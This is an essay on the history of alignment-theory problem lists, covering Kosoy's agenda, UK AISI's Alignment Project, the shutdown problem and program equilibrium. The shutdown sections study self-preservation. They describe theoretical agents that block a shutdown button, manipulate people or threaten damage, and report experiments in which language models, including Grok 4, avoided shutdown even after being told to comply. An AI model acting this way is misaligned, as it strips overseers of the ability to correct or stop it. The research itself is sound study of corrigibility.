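Kosoy proves that few mistakes are possible exactly when there are not too many strings of low complexity. Suppose that 1,024 strings of 0s and 1s could be the right one. A predictor that always guesses the next bit found in most of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. Anybody can now propose a measure of complexity and count the strings that score low on it. It is still open whether a fast algorithm can do about as well as this slow one, and a proof can settle that for each measure.

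One of her measures is the length of the shortest straight-line program for the string. Such a program is a list of rules, each of which either gives a single symbol or joins two earlier strings. The program can be much shorter than the string, as with the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001. Each step appends a copy of the string so far with the 0s and 1s swapped. If A is the string so far and B is the swapped copy, the next A is AB and the next B is BA, so two rules double the length. About 40 rules produce more than a million digits, even though the sequence never settles into a repeating cycle.

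Kosoy's algorithm makes at most m log n mistakes, up to a constant factor, on a string of length n with a program of m rules. For a million digits of Thue–Morse, m log n is about 800. The algorithm is based on LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. She found it "somewhat remarkable" that apparently nobody had used LZ77 for prediction before. Researchers who study strings had developed the necessary tools but were working on different questions.

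In her announcement of *Stringological sequence prediction I*, she calls the gap between theory and practical algorithms the most serious criticism of her agenda and of agent foundations in general. She writes that the agenda's models had until then been either very simple or impossible to compute. When a reader asked how well the new algorithm predicts ordinary text, she replied that she hadn't tried it and that strings without randomness were "just a toy model."

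She plans to extend the results to random processes, then to agents that act, and then to agents that reason about their own computations. She thinks researchers would then arguably have solved the problem of giving a system the goals its designers intended. That goal is a very long way from predicting the Thue–Morse sequence, and each step could fail. But the theorem holds even if the rest of the plan fails, which makes it a safer result for a student than a partial answer to "What is an agent?"

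The first paper left a question about a related measure of complexity for a sequel. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) takes up that question, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines a tradeoff between a predictor's efficiency and how much it can express. So problems in this part of the agenda do get answers within months, though so far mostly from the person who posed them.

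### The Alignment Project's research areas

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began publishing problems for university researchers and offering funding to work on them. Governments, companies and charities support its Alignment Project. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Amazon, Anthropic and AISI's Canadian counterpart among the partners. The advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners.

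UK AISI's alignment team starts by sketching an argument that some future AI system would be safe, then looks for gaps in it. AISI expects that researchers can state many of these gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, much as MIRI looked for neglected topics. But MIRI avoided problems that many academics were already studying, while AISI wants problems that academics already have the tools to solve. AISI's preference is close to what the participant in the 2023 dialogue had recommended.

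The page on learning theory, one of several research areas, has eight headings, the last of which is "Inner Alignment and Agent Foundations." Each comes with a summary, an explanation of why it matters and suggested reading. UK AISI lists 59 numbered problems in all. It calls 32 of them established and knows of no prior work on the other 27, so a student can see which problems already have a literature. Some of the problems are still to find a definition. One is to find "the right formal language" for reasoning about agents with limited computing power, which is similar to what Wentworth asked for.

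Six of the 59 problems cite Kosoy. One of them, on hidden rewards, puts an old difficulty in more mathematical terms. People care about things such as suffering and biodiversity, which an AI system never observes directly. AISI suggests modelling this as a world with a hidden state and a true reward that depends on it. The system gets only partial observations and, occasionally, a person's rating. AISI asks when the system could work out the true reward from everything it could ever see, and how much data it would need. If it can't, AISI asks whether it could at least find upper and lower limits on the true reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

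This gives a student much more to prove than MIRI's ontology identification does, and even a negative answer would lead to another question. It is easier partly because the student chooses the hidden states, which MIRI's version did not allow. Friedl and colleagues made a similar simplification when they formalized ELK.

Another problem AISI takes from Kosoy is less definite than it looks. AISI asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time, even if the environment contains traps (irreversible mistakes) and isn't among the algorithm's hypotheses. It suggests password-guessing games as the standard test. But Kosoy had already described a case that no algorithm can handle. Suppose one door leads to a reward of one point every day forever and the other to nothing, with no way back and no clue which is which. In one of the two possible worlds, any algorithm has at least an even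 chance of choosing wrongly, so its expected regret grows by at least half a point every day.

Taken literally, under the usual definition of regret, the answer to AISI's question is therefore no. The question becomes interesting once somebody restricts the traps or changes the definition. For example, Kosoy proposes starting with some actions known to be safe and comparing the agent only with others that discover new safe actions in the same way. A student who read AISI's page without Kosoy's agenda might miss that choosing such a standard is most of the problem.

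At launch, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* described a £15 million fund that would give researchers in any discipline up to £1 million. UK AISI has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or roughly £450,000 each. Unlike the $5,000 prizes in the ELK contest, a grant of that size can pay for a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher for several years, and universities know how to value it.

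The number of awards is good evidence that the project attracted researchers, but weaker evidence that they worked on the listed problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the project two goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Much research on the first goal has nothing to do with agent foundations. Kosoy, whose problems AISI cites, credits the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and two other funders for *Stringological sequence prediction II*, but not AISI.

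## The shutdown problem and program equilibrium: two problems that academics took up

The lists of 2023 left out utility indifference, but computer scientists and philosophers have published on it and closely related problems for years. Academics have studied program equilibrium for even longer. These two problems are the best evidence that outsiders will work on questions from alignment theory, although academics began studying program equilibrium before alignment theorists did.

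### The shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A capable system could prevent this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the system indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

He then worked on a more general question with three MIRI researchers. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it, even when it has a different goal from the one they intended. MIRI announced the paper in October 2014, two months before publishing its agenda. To study corrigibility on a small scale, Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem. They asked for a utility function, a score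 that the agent tries to make as high as possible on average, that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest idea is to give the agent a fixed score for shutting down. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its task, and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button first. The agent can interfere to change that chance to 10 or 90 percent, but the effort reduces its score for finishing the task to 9. The table gives the agent's average score for each choice.

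| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If shutting down scores too little, the agent does best by preventing the button press, and if it scores too much, the agent does best by causing one. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A score of 10 works here only until the agent's prospects change. If it won a lottery and could score 1,000 by continuing, it would have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.

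Utility indifference solves this by adjusting the score for shutting down. Whatever the agent does first, it expects the same average score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't sacrifice any score to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues also proved that, before the button is pressed or left alone, such an agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press it. This has two bad consequences.

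The first involves a coin toss. The agent scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so if it only watches, it expects 5. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average score without a press is 10. Because the agent gets that same score for a press, it now expects 10 however the coin lands, and it builds the arm even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that couldn't reach its button might instead threaten to do damage after bad luck, so that people would press it.

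The second concerns the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and the job is worth 10 if it leaves out the code that stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button, or 9.9 if it includes the code. Without that code, a shutdown might be a disaster with a score of −1,000. But the adjustment then rises to 1,010, which brings the agent's total back to 10, so the agent leaves out the code to gain a tenth of a point.

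Soares and colleagues thought a better theory of counterfactuals, another problem on MIRI's list, might fix the first failure. They were less hopeful about the second because the balancing that makes the agent indifferent causes it. They also found it hard to say what the fourth and fifth conditions require together, since an agent that put preserving its shutdown behavior above all else might use all its resources to check that it could still shut down.

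In November 2021, Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, found a similar difficulty in another small model, in which an agent ends up in state A, B or C. By default, people correct the agent so that it goes to A, but it can disable the correction and choose for itself. If it cares only about where it ends up, it has a reason to disable the correction unless it values A at least as much as B and C. For it to let people send it to B or C as well, it has to value all three equally, which leaves it without a goal.

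The agent could instead value being corrected. To accept every correction willingly, it would have to prefer each corrected outcome to each uncorrected one. Then, if people were content to leave it alone, it would have a reason to manipulate them into correcting it. Turner proved this for a single environment and for agents that judge final outcomes. A designer could penalize disabling the correction, but Turner regarded that as a crude prohibition and not a real solution.

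### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, tried a different approach in their Off-Switch Game of 2017. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes it, an agent lets a person switch it off because it is uncertain about its own goal and can learn from the person's decision.

Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0. If it waits, the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one, for an average of 5. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, but that reason disappears once it is certain what the owner wants.

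*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) also considers a robot that knows something its owner doesn't. If the robot can see that a plan is good but the owner can't, the owner may shut the robot down by mistake, so even a robot that shares the owner's goals can have a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues had raised a more basic objection in 2015. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and let it learn what that involves. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The agent's uncertainty helps only if the programmers have correctly described what it is uncertain about.

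### Thornley's three theorems

The Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley published *The shutdown problem* (2024) in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, after first developing the work as an entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest. Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how a rational agent should choose. Thornley proposed a third branch, "constructive decision theory," to study how people want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way. He expected a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that an agent meeting those conditions stays safe to shut down, and a training method. Philosophers already knew how to supply the conditions and the proof.

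His First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Two of the conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the act itself.

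The Second Theorem shows how hard it is to avoid such preferences. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long life to three in a short one. In at least 30 pairs, it has a reason to care whether the button is pressed.

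According to the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. The time and energy that interfering takes might still lead an agent to leave the button alone, but this is less likely if the agent is patient.

Soares and colleagues' theorems were about agents that maximize an average score, while Thornley's cover a wider class. They also help others organize the search, since a designer who wants to be sure an agent won't interfere must make it violate at least one of the conditions. Utility indifference violates the condition that preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available. Thornley thought this approach showed some promise but accepted the 2015 objections. He looked quickly through the conditions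 and found none that were clearly both possible and useful to violate.

### Incomplete preferences and the replies

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. A person who can't rank a career in law against one in music may still be unable to rank them after the law firm offers another dollar. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because a person who was exactly indifferent would prefer law once the firm offered the extra dollar.

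Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. Such an agent prefers five facts to four in a long life but has no preference between any long life and any short one. Thornley proves that, with further conditions, this leads to a property he calls Neutrality+, and he expects these agents not to give anything up to avoid an early shutdown. They might still build successors that resist shutdown, but they would not give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice.

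*Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the proposal in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and in language models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an experiment of this kind by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. An agent moved around a small grid collecting coins and could step on a square that delayed its shutdown. Training rewarded it for choosing each possible run length about equally often and for collecting as many coins as it could in a run of that length. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

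Thorstad objects that this makes Thornley's agents less useful. In his version of the example, an agent has two steps but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent would press it to collect more coins, but Thornley's agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. Because the run can have only two lengths, Thornley's agent still gets at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the ordinary agent would be to resist shutdown.

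Thorstad also questions what the First Theorem implies. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked. An agent asked to shut down likewise learns that people expect something bad to happen, and if it cares about people, it may then prefer to stop. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but doubted that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of what people want and still not cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. They agree that the theorem is valid but disagree about which of its conditions future agents will meet.

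Researchers can now test some of this. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models solved math problems and learned partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. After an instruction to comply with shutdown, two of them avoided it at most 2 percent of the time, but xAI's Grok 4 still avoided it 72 percent of the time. Another team eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. Thorstad is right that this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since nothing was at stake in the math problems, but these experiments have brought a new group of outside researchers to the shutdown problem. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of a model's behavior into shutdown tests, still cites both the 2015 paper and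 Thornley.

### Games between programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player normally does better by defecting. In the 1980s, game theorists asked what would change if each player submitted a computer program to play once on their behalf, and the programs could read each other's code. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

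The earliest solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both people submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither person gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept in 2004 in *Games and Economic Behavior*, and other game theorists soon extended it, including in *Econometrica*, a top economics journal.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that can cooperate without having identical code. When cooperation requires identical code, changing one character makes two copies defect against each other. If two programs each ran the other to see what it would do, neither would ever finish, so the paper uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects otherwise, so no opponent can take advantage of it.

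When FairBot plays itself, it isn't obvious whether either copy will find a proof that the other cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem to show that both will. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and the copies cooperate. The same argument works for two versions of FairBot written in different programming languages.

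FairBot also cooperates with programs that would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a mistake and compared it to infecting your friends with a cold to reward the virus for not making you sicker. Their program PrudentBot therefore adds a test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against itself | Against FairBot |
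|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system for the added test. FairBot defects against the program that always defects, because there is no proof that this program will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

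These are theorems, so anyone who knows the logic can check them, and two of the researchers wrote a program that checked them. But there is no best program in general, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Barasz and colleagues ended their paper with five open problems. The first is to find a "natural, nonvacuous, and nontrivial definition" of the best program within their framework. The others concern more expressive programs, other games, probabilities and more than two players.

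FairBot's search for proofs has no limit, but a real program would have to stop at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the result for programs with limited resources. Critch writes that he looked for it largely because Paul Christiano believed such a result should exist. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work in 2019.

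Other researchers solved the simulation problem without Löb's theorem. Their program cooperates at once with a small probability, say 10 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. Each simulation has some chance of ending immediately, so the chain eventually stops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program and a proof-based FairBot can cooperate with each other. In machine learning, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation in an appendix.

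### Critch's request for a simpler proof

On November 24, 2022, Critch posted a much smaller problem on LessWrong. He wanted a proof of Löb's theorem based on the way a program can print its own code, so that he could write an easier cartoon guide to the theorem. LessWrong's collection of posts on open problems lists 35 comments on the post, which shows that readers were interested but not that anyone solved the problem.

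By February 2023, about ten weeks later, Critch had described a simpler route to cooperation based on a lemma by James Payor. It requires a different program from FairBot. Let E be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let S be the statement "if E is provable, then E is true." Each program cooperates if it can prove S. The argument takes only a few steps:

1. If E is true, so is S, because S only says that E holds under a certain condition.
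2. Therefore, if E is provable, S is provable too.
3. If S is provable, both programs cooperate, so E is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that if E is provable, E is true. That is S, so S now has a proof.
5. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

This did much of what the question was meant to achieve, since it explains cooperation without Löb's theorem. It isn't a new proof of the theorem, and it is less clear whether anyone found exactly the proof Critch wanted. Still, a reader could check an answer in minutes, and a partial one arrived in less time than many journals take to review a paper.

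### How the two problems do on the four tests

The wording of both problems has lasted fairly well. Tennenholtz's definition of program equilibrium is still in use. Thornley reduced Soares and colleagues' five shutdown conditions to three, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) repeats them almost unchanged. Thorstad drops the condition that an agent must not cause its own shutdown and considers only situations that could end in catastrophe, but he explains each change.

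Both problems also pass the test of outside work, for different reasons. Economists and computer scientists had been discussing program equilibrium for about thirty years when Barasz and colleagues developed their paper at a MIRI workshop in 2013, so academics did not inherit the problem from MIRI. The shutdown problem is a better example of inheritance because it came from alignment researchers, and philosophers and computer scientists then kept the question but changed the methods. Anyone who knows decision theory can understand its setup, a button and three choices, without first accepting a theory of agency.

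People agree less about what would solve the shutdown problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance, and evaluates the method against the 2015 conditions. *The Oversight Game* credits Nayebi with a framework that provably meets criteria for corrigibility. Yet in 2026 Thorstad still treats how much a solution would require giving up as an open question, and nobody has announced that the problem is closed. A claim about a particular pair of programs is much easier to settle, although finding the best program still partly depends on defining "best".

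Work on either problem can earn academic credit. Papers have appeared in the journals already mentioned, and *Corrigibility Transformation* was a poster at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. A student working on one of these problems doesn't have to persuade a philosophy or economics department that the field exists, just as a topologist doesn't have to explain what a Kirby problem is.

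Doctoral theses are harder to match to either problem. Turner's 2022 thesis on avoiding power-seeking includes results on why many goals favor avoiding shutdown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the work on the Off-Switch Game, wrote his 2021 Berkeley dissertation on the broader problem of aligning an AI system with the person it serves. Universities will thus award doctorates for closely related work, but neither student simply took the five conditions of 2015 and tried to meet them. For program equilibrium, journal articles are still the clearest evidence that the work earns academic credit.

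## Explanations for why the lists did not last, tested against the cases

The table applies the four tests to the main cases. The entries are judgments, and the newest cases have had little time to pass or fail.

| Case | Wording lasts | Outsiders work on it | People agree on what would solve it | Solving it earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby list | Yes | Yes | For most problems | Yes, while a problem is in fashion |
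| MIRI's 2014 agenda | The topics more than the questions | On a few problems | Rarely | Little |
| ELK | The question, but not the standard for solving it | Yes | No | For experiments |
| ARC's later formal problems | No, but ARC explained the changes | A few | For the 2026 contest | Some, mostly for people who worked with ARC |
| Individuals' lists of 2023 | No shared wording | Little evidence | Rarely | Little evidence |
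| Kosoy's agenda | Mostly, with updates | A few | For the narrower problems | Little evidence |
| UK AISI's research areas | Too early to tell | Probably, with funding | For some problems | Grants so far |
| Shutdown problem | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Program equilibrium | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

The Kirby list is the only list that does well on all four tests, since the last two rows are single problems. Its contrast with MIRI's list is less extreme than it looks, though, because K3 kept only a small percentage of K2's open problems, and academics still work on a problem closely related to at least one of MIRI's fifteen. Both fields drop old problems and take up new ones, but only topologists still have a list that people consult.

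People have offered at least six explanations for this. They overlap, and someone who holds one usually accepts some of the others.

### The problems asked for definitions

According to *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page from Altair's research group Dovetail, people in agent foundations roughly agree on which phenomena they want to understand but not on concepts or methods. The group therefore describes many of its research problems as finding definitions or reducing confusion. On this explanation, the lists faded because nobody could tell when such a problem was solved.

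In a dialogue about how fields form, Altair and his collaborator Elizabeth discussed how people come to accept a definition. People can't check a definition of "effective method" (a calculation that a person could carry out) against the world as they can check a claim about how fast an apple falls. Altair expects agreement to come when somebody publishes a framework and readers recognize it as right. His examples are Turing's definition of computation and Shannon's definition of information. Shannon derived his from a few intuitive axioms, then proved theorems that were clearly useful for building communication systems. When Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion yet, Altair said no.

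Alonzo Church proposed a definition of computability before Turing did, but Gödel, the leading logician of the time, did not accept it. Turing's definition convinced him, although the two pick out exactly the same functions. Someone who works on a definition-seeking problem therefore has to find both the definition and an argument that persuades others to accept it.

Naturalized induction fits this explanation well, since two people could prove theorems from different definitions without either refuting the other. The no-coincidence conjecture fits it badly, because few outsiders have worked on it even though it has a precise statement. The shutdown problem also fits badly, since philosophers and computer scientists took it up while still disagreeing about what would solve it.

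The shutdown problem and ELK both attracted outsiders, and in both cases an outsider can show that a proposal fails. This seems to matter more for attracting people than an exact account of success, and naturalized induction has neither.

### People disputed whether the problems mattered

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016 that MIRI's problems were relevant to AI systems built by deep learning, and critics have continued the argument. One, commenting on *Agent foundations*, thinks that people overrate elegant mathematics because they hear only about the parts that turned out to be useful. The critic argues that for each simple model that captures something real, there are many similar-looking models that don't, and sees no way to tell them apart without experiments.

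Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments also come to nothing, and listed ideas that began with thought rather than data, including Einstein's about simultaneity, Landauer's limit on the energy cost of computing, and Turing machines. The critic answered that such ideas succeeded only because scientists went on to test and correct them. This is a good answer about Einstein but a weaker one about Turing, since mathematicians accepted his definition without an experiment, although people learned how useful it was by building computers.

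Disputed relevance explains why researchers outside MIRI worked on some parts of its first agenda more than others. Researchers at Berkeley published on corrigibility and value specification but left the theory of ideal reasoning mostly to MIRI, as Dewey pointed out. MIRI's second agenda is harder to explain this way, because MIRI designed it for machine learning and it had still lost its own category by 2018. Researchers who wanted problems of that kind could get them from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so relevance may have drawn them to the topic but not to MIRI's list.

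Program equilibrium fits this explanation worst, because game theorists studied it for decades without needing a view about AI risk. Researchers outside alignment apparently want a problem to matter to their own field. Lipshitz's torsion problem did not matter enough to topologists, and three students turned it down. Doubts about deep learning would explain why machine learning researchers and funders stayed away from logical uncertainty, but not why more logicians didn't take it up for its own sake.

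### Nobody maintained the lists or gave credit

Matt MacDermott gave part of this explanation in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, where he noted that academics had no introduction they could cite to justify a project. His own attempt at a list ended as a set of summaries. The K3 organizers describe the opposite situation in topology. In the report that AIM quotes, they call solving a Kirby problem a "signature achievement" and say that people who solve one usually say so in their papers.

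Upkeep is a separate matter from credit, and a list can last without much upkeep. Topologists kept using the first Kirby list for nineteen years without a new edition. MIRI's agenda is only twelve years old, so the lack of a maintained edition can't be enough to explain why people stopped consulting it.

The explanation based on credit fits the cases better. The cases in the table where outsiders have kept working for many years are also the ones where journals and departments reward the work. ELK is a partial exception because prize money attracted many entrants, but much of the later work consisted of experiments that machine learning researchers could publish.

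It is less clear that credit is the cause. *Philosophical Studies* presumably published Thornley's paper because its reviewers thought it was good philosophy, so credit may follow from a problem's other merits. In the same dialogue with MacDermott, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested why reviewers might withhold credit from good work. He thinks much scientific progress comes from small "pockets" of people who build up specialized knowledge over a long time. Such a group may have solved three parts of a question and be stuck on the fourth, with nothing to show outsiders. But he adds that many people who claim such expertise are frauds or mistaken. A thesis committee that can't tell these people from real experts can reasonably be cautious.

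### The authors changed direction or stopped publishing

People who wanted to use MIRI's problems, such as the student who feared duplicating unpublished work, tend to favor this explanation. Soares's unpublished solution to the original tiling agents problem is the clearest case in its favor.

However, the dates don't support secrecy as the main cause. MIRI had already added a second agenda and replaced its categories before it announced that it would keep most new results private. It was still publishing normally in 2016, when reviewers found most of its work unimpressive.

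In the 2018 announcement, Soares also said that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. It had needed recruits whose research taste was extremely close to its own. If MIRI had this much trouble passing its problems on to people it was paying, strangers would probably have struggled even with full access to its results.

Other cases show that work on a problem can continue after its authors leave. MIRI's researchers moved on from the shutdown problem, but philosophers and computer scientists kept working on it. Kirby told Quanta Magazine that he was involved in only a modest number of the problems in K3. Authors' departures reveal whether anyone else had adopted their problems, but don't explain why, in some cases, nobody had.

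### The field is too young

Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic," a term from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a mature science depends on a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and examples. Before a science has one, competing schools disagree about the basics. His examples include the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters, and each writer had to start again from the foundations.

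According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, one function of a paradigm is to supply scientists with puzzles to solve. In Kuhn's narrow sense, as summarized in the teaching notes *Kuhn, Chapter 3*, a puzzle is a problem that researchers can be confident has a solution, with rules that limit what may count as one. Scientists learn to solve puzzles from solved problems, which Kuhn called exemplars. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use a solved problem as a template and recognize that a new one is like it in some respects. Students do this when they work through textbook exercises.

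If Kuhn is right, a problem list mostly records puzzles that a shared framework has already made possible. William Thurston, for example, gave topologists both a framework and a list in a 1982 paper. He proposed that every three-dimensional manifold (with some technical conditions) can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries, and he ended the paper with 24 questions. Mathematicians have since answered nearly all of them.

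Among the alignment cases, MacDermott's unfinished list fits this explanation best, because the frameworks he had to cover did not have the same problems. Kuhn's exemplars may also explain why ELK was easier to join than MIRI's agenda, because the published rounds of the builder's game gave newcomers solved examples to imitate.

*No one-size-fit-all epistemic strategy*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, objects that Kuhn expects a mature science to have a single paradigm, whereas many advances needed several approaches at once. A reader replied that Kuhn was describing change after a paradigm is established, and that he too expected approaches to compete before then. In the dialogue with MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, Nora Ammann wanted agent foundations to be broad in its methods and assumptions but fairly narrow in its leading questions. A group that managed this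 would have something like a problem list without a paradigm.

Kuhn wrote that a paradigm wins acceptance by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute, so people can share some problems before they share a framework. The K3 organizers go further and credit Kirby's first two lists with bringing diverse ideas together. The first list, K1, appeared just before Freedman, Thurston and Donaldson transformed the field, and topologists kept using it afterward. The Kirby lists are the best evidence against the claim that a list can't help to create a framework, but the evidence is limited because topologists agreed throughout on what a knot and a manifold were.

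The shutdown problem fits the explanation worst. It came from the same young field and the same authors as naturalized induction. Philosophers could work on it because they already had decision theory, which supplied the concepts and the standards of proof. Researchers can evidently use a mature field's framework to work on a problem from an immature one, and UK AISI is now trying to arrange this.

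The term "pre-paradigmatic" can also be misread as a promise that the field will mature. Altair's critic quotes a discussion of two imaginary groups of early astronomers. One insists that planets must move in circles, and the other that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles but closer to the truth. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that the lesson would be different if the groups were sociologists trying to find out what makes people happy. Nobody yet knows which case agency more closely resembles.

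Kuhn thought that the most pressing practical problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. Scientists can neglect such problems for good professional reasons. If alignment is a problem of this kind, the field may not develop a list even as it matures.

### Two mathematicians on lists and theories

Mathematicians disagree about how much weight to give listed problems. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers distinguished theory-builders, who solve problems to understand mathematics better, from problem-solvers, who want to understand mathematics so they can solve more problems. Nearly every mathematician does some of both, so the distinction is about their aims.

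Gowers was defending the problem-solvers, particularly in combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as networks. A newcomer there can often start on a problem without much reading. The subject also has general ideas, but they tend to be loose principles instead of grand theorems. One such principle is that a random structure is worth trying when the best possible one seems likely to be evenly spread out.

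Agent foundations may therefore lack a list partly because it is a theory-building subject, rather than because it is young, and it might still lack one when it is mature. Lidman suspects that topologists value general theories less than symplectic geometers do, which is consistent with this explanation. But Thurston was a theory-builder and wrote an excellent list of 24 questions, so theory-building would only make a list less likely.

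Thurston drew a different lesson in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), arguing that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics. Early in his career he worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He proved so many theorems so quickly that mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject because he would leave little for them to prove. Most people left the field within a few years, although he thought many interesting questions remained.

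Thurston decided that he had misunderstood what his colleagues wanted. He had given them powerful theorems, but they also wanted to understand the subject themselves, and they needed what he called "theorem-credits" for their careers. When he turned to three-dimensional manifolds, he spent much more effort on teaching his way of thinking and left many theorems for others to prove. His experience supports the explanation based on credit more than the one based on youth, because foliation theory had clear definitions and rapid progress, and people still left when they seemed to have nothing to gain by staying.

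### Expectations of advanced AI

A thesis takes years, and a problem on the Kirby list can last for decades. Anyone who expects very capable AI sooner than that has a reason to work on something else. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential." Altair wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) that he thought one more person would do more good by slowing AI development than by joining his field, but he stayed because he considered himself unusually suited to theory.

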